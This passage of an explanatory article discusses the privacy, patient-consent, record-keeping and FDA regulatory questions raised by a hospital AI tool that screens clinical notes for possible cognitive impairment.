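It does nothing to prevent misuse or theft inside the hospital. Estiri told Fierce Healthcare that a good laptop is powerful enough to run the models. That helps poorly funded hospitals, but it also means that a copy of the notes could end up on a laptop that gets lost. At the January study's average of 16 or 17 notes per patient, 10,000 patients would have about 165,000 notes, which would be better kept on a secure server.

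Pythia also creates new text that needs protection, because the Specialist's explanations and the Improvers' critiques may quote the notes. A Summarizer could copy a distinctive detail from a critique into the finished prompt, so a hospital should have someone read the prompt before sharing it with another site.

The flag is new sensitive information. The man's chart contained three scattered remarks, and the screen would add a statement that he may have a cognitive problem. Keeping that statement on a local server doesn't control who inside the hospital reads it or what they do with it.

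### Should patients know?

US health privacy law generally lets a hospital use records for treatment and its own operations without asking each patient, so a hospital might not need individual consent to run the screen. It would still need to decide whether to tell patients.

The argument against asking patients for permission is that clinicians already read old notes without it, and the system only helps them do so thoroughly. An opt-in form might also exclude the people who most need help, since someone with failing memory is less likely to return it. But patients who mention a lapse during a visit about their blood pressure probably don't expect a program to search three years of such remarks for signs of dementia. Some people would rather not know, and others might stop confiding in their doctor if they discovered the screening later.

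A reasonable compromise would be for the hospital to tell all patients plainly about the tool, give them an easy way to opt out, and then speak personally with anyone still flagged after the nurse's check. Patients should not first learn of the concern from an online record.

Estiri told Live Science that the system's findings and reasons would appear "as part of the clinical record itself". This would make the evidence easy to check, but it would also add 180 false flags to the records of 10,000 patients. Another doctor might mistake a flag for a diagnosis and give less weight to what the patient says. Life and long-term care insurers often ask applicants for medical records, so a flag could affect an application.

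The hospital could reduce these risks by keeping unreviewed flags in a separate work list. A clinician who confirmed a concern would record it in the chart in their own words, and one who rejected it would delete the flag from the list. The hospital would still need a log of rejected flags for monitoring, with tighter limits on who could see it.

### Does the FDA regulate such software?

Probably not actively, if the hospital words the flag carefully and shows doctors the evidence. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes some decision-support software from the legal definition of a medical device, and FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the exclusion. The agency issued this guidance on 6 January 2026 and replaced it with a slightly corrected version on 29 January. The guidance is not binding. According to the transcript in Innolitics' *2026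 FDA Guidance* (2026), software has to meet all four of these criteria:

1. It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as heart tracings.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

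The January system seems to meet the first two criteria because it reads only text and the guidance counts symptoms and discharge summaries as medical information.

The third criterion is less certain. Software fails it by giving a specific diagnostic "output or directive", and a flag reading "cognitive impairment" might well count as one. Even a cautious flag would probably have failed under the agency's 2022 guidance, which applied this rule to any statement that a patient "may exhibit signs" of a disease. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) point out in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that the new version drops that wording but doesn't say that such software now meets the criterion.

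If only one recommendation is clinically appropriate and the software otherwise qualifies, the FDA does not intend to enforce its device requirements. This guidance is more limited than Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) suggests in describing such software as potentially "non-device". Gonzalez and Newberger explain that the agency could also withdraw its leniency later.

None of the examples in the FDA's guidance is a program that searches notes for undiagnosed cognitive problems. One of the closest is a program that sorts patients with chronic back pain into a recommended course of care, such as referral to a surgeon, and it falls under the leniency policy. Another uses a patient's symptoms to produce a prioritised list of diagnostic tests. The FDA treats that program as non-device software if it also meets the fourth criterion. A reminder about preventive care can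 also qualify, but the FDA's examples are based on practice guidelines, and the US Preventive Services Task Force does not recommend cognitive screening. The hospital would therefore have a stronger case that its program is non-device software if the flag listed options for the doctor to consider, such as a short cognitive test, a hearing check and a review of medicines.

The FDA recommends that developers meet the fourth criterion by telling doctors in plain language what the software reads, how they built and tested it, and what is missing from a patient's data. The Specialist's written explanations would help. Doctors would also need to know that the original test covered one hospital network and that the software missed 38% of documented concerns in that test. One example in the guidance is a mammogram follow-up tool trained on 100,000 cases from ten sites. It still counts as a device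 because its developers did not adequately explain its inputs, its validation data or the reasons for each recommendation.

This criterion also concerns *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too heavily on an automated suggestion. The FDA's definition includes failing to act because the software gave no prompt. The doctors of the 380 patients whose concerns this system missed could make that mistake, so the hospital should warn doctors about it.

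The exclusion covers only recommendations to health professionals. If the hospital designed the system to send its flags directly to patients or their families, the software would meet the definition of a device.

Software that qualifies for the exclusion doesn't need FDA review before doctors use it. Gonzalez and Newberger warn that tools offering risk scores or likely diagnoses may endanger patients if nobody has properly validated them. The hospital's own test might be the only independent check on the January system before nurses start receiving its flags.
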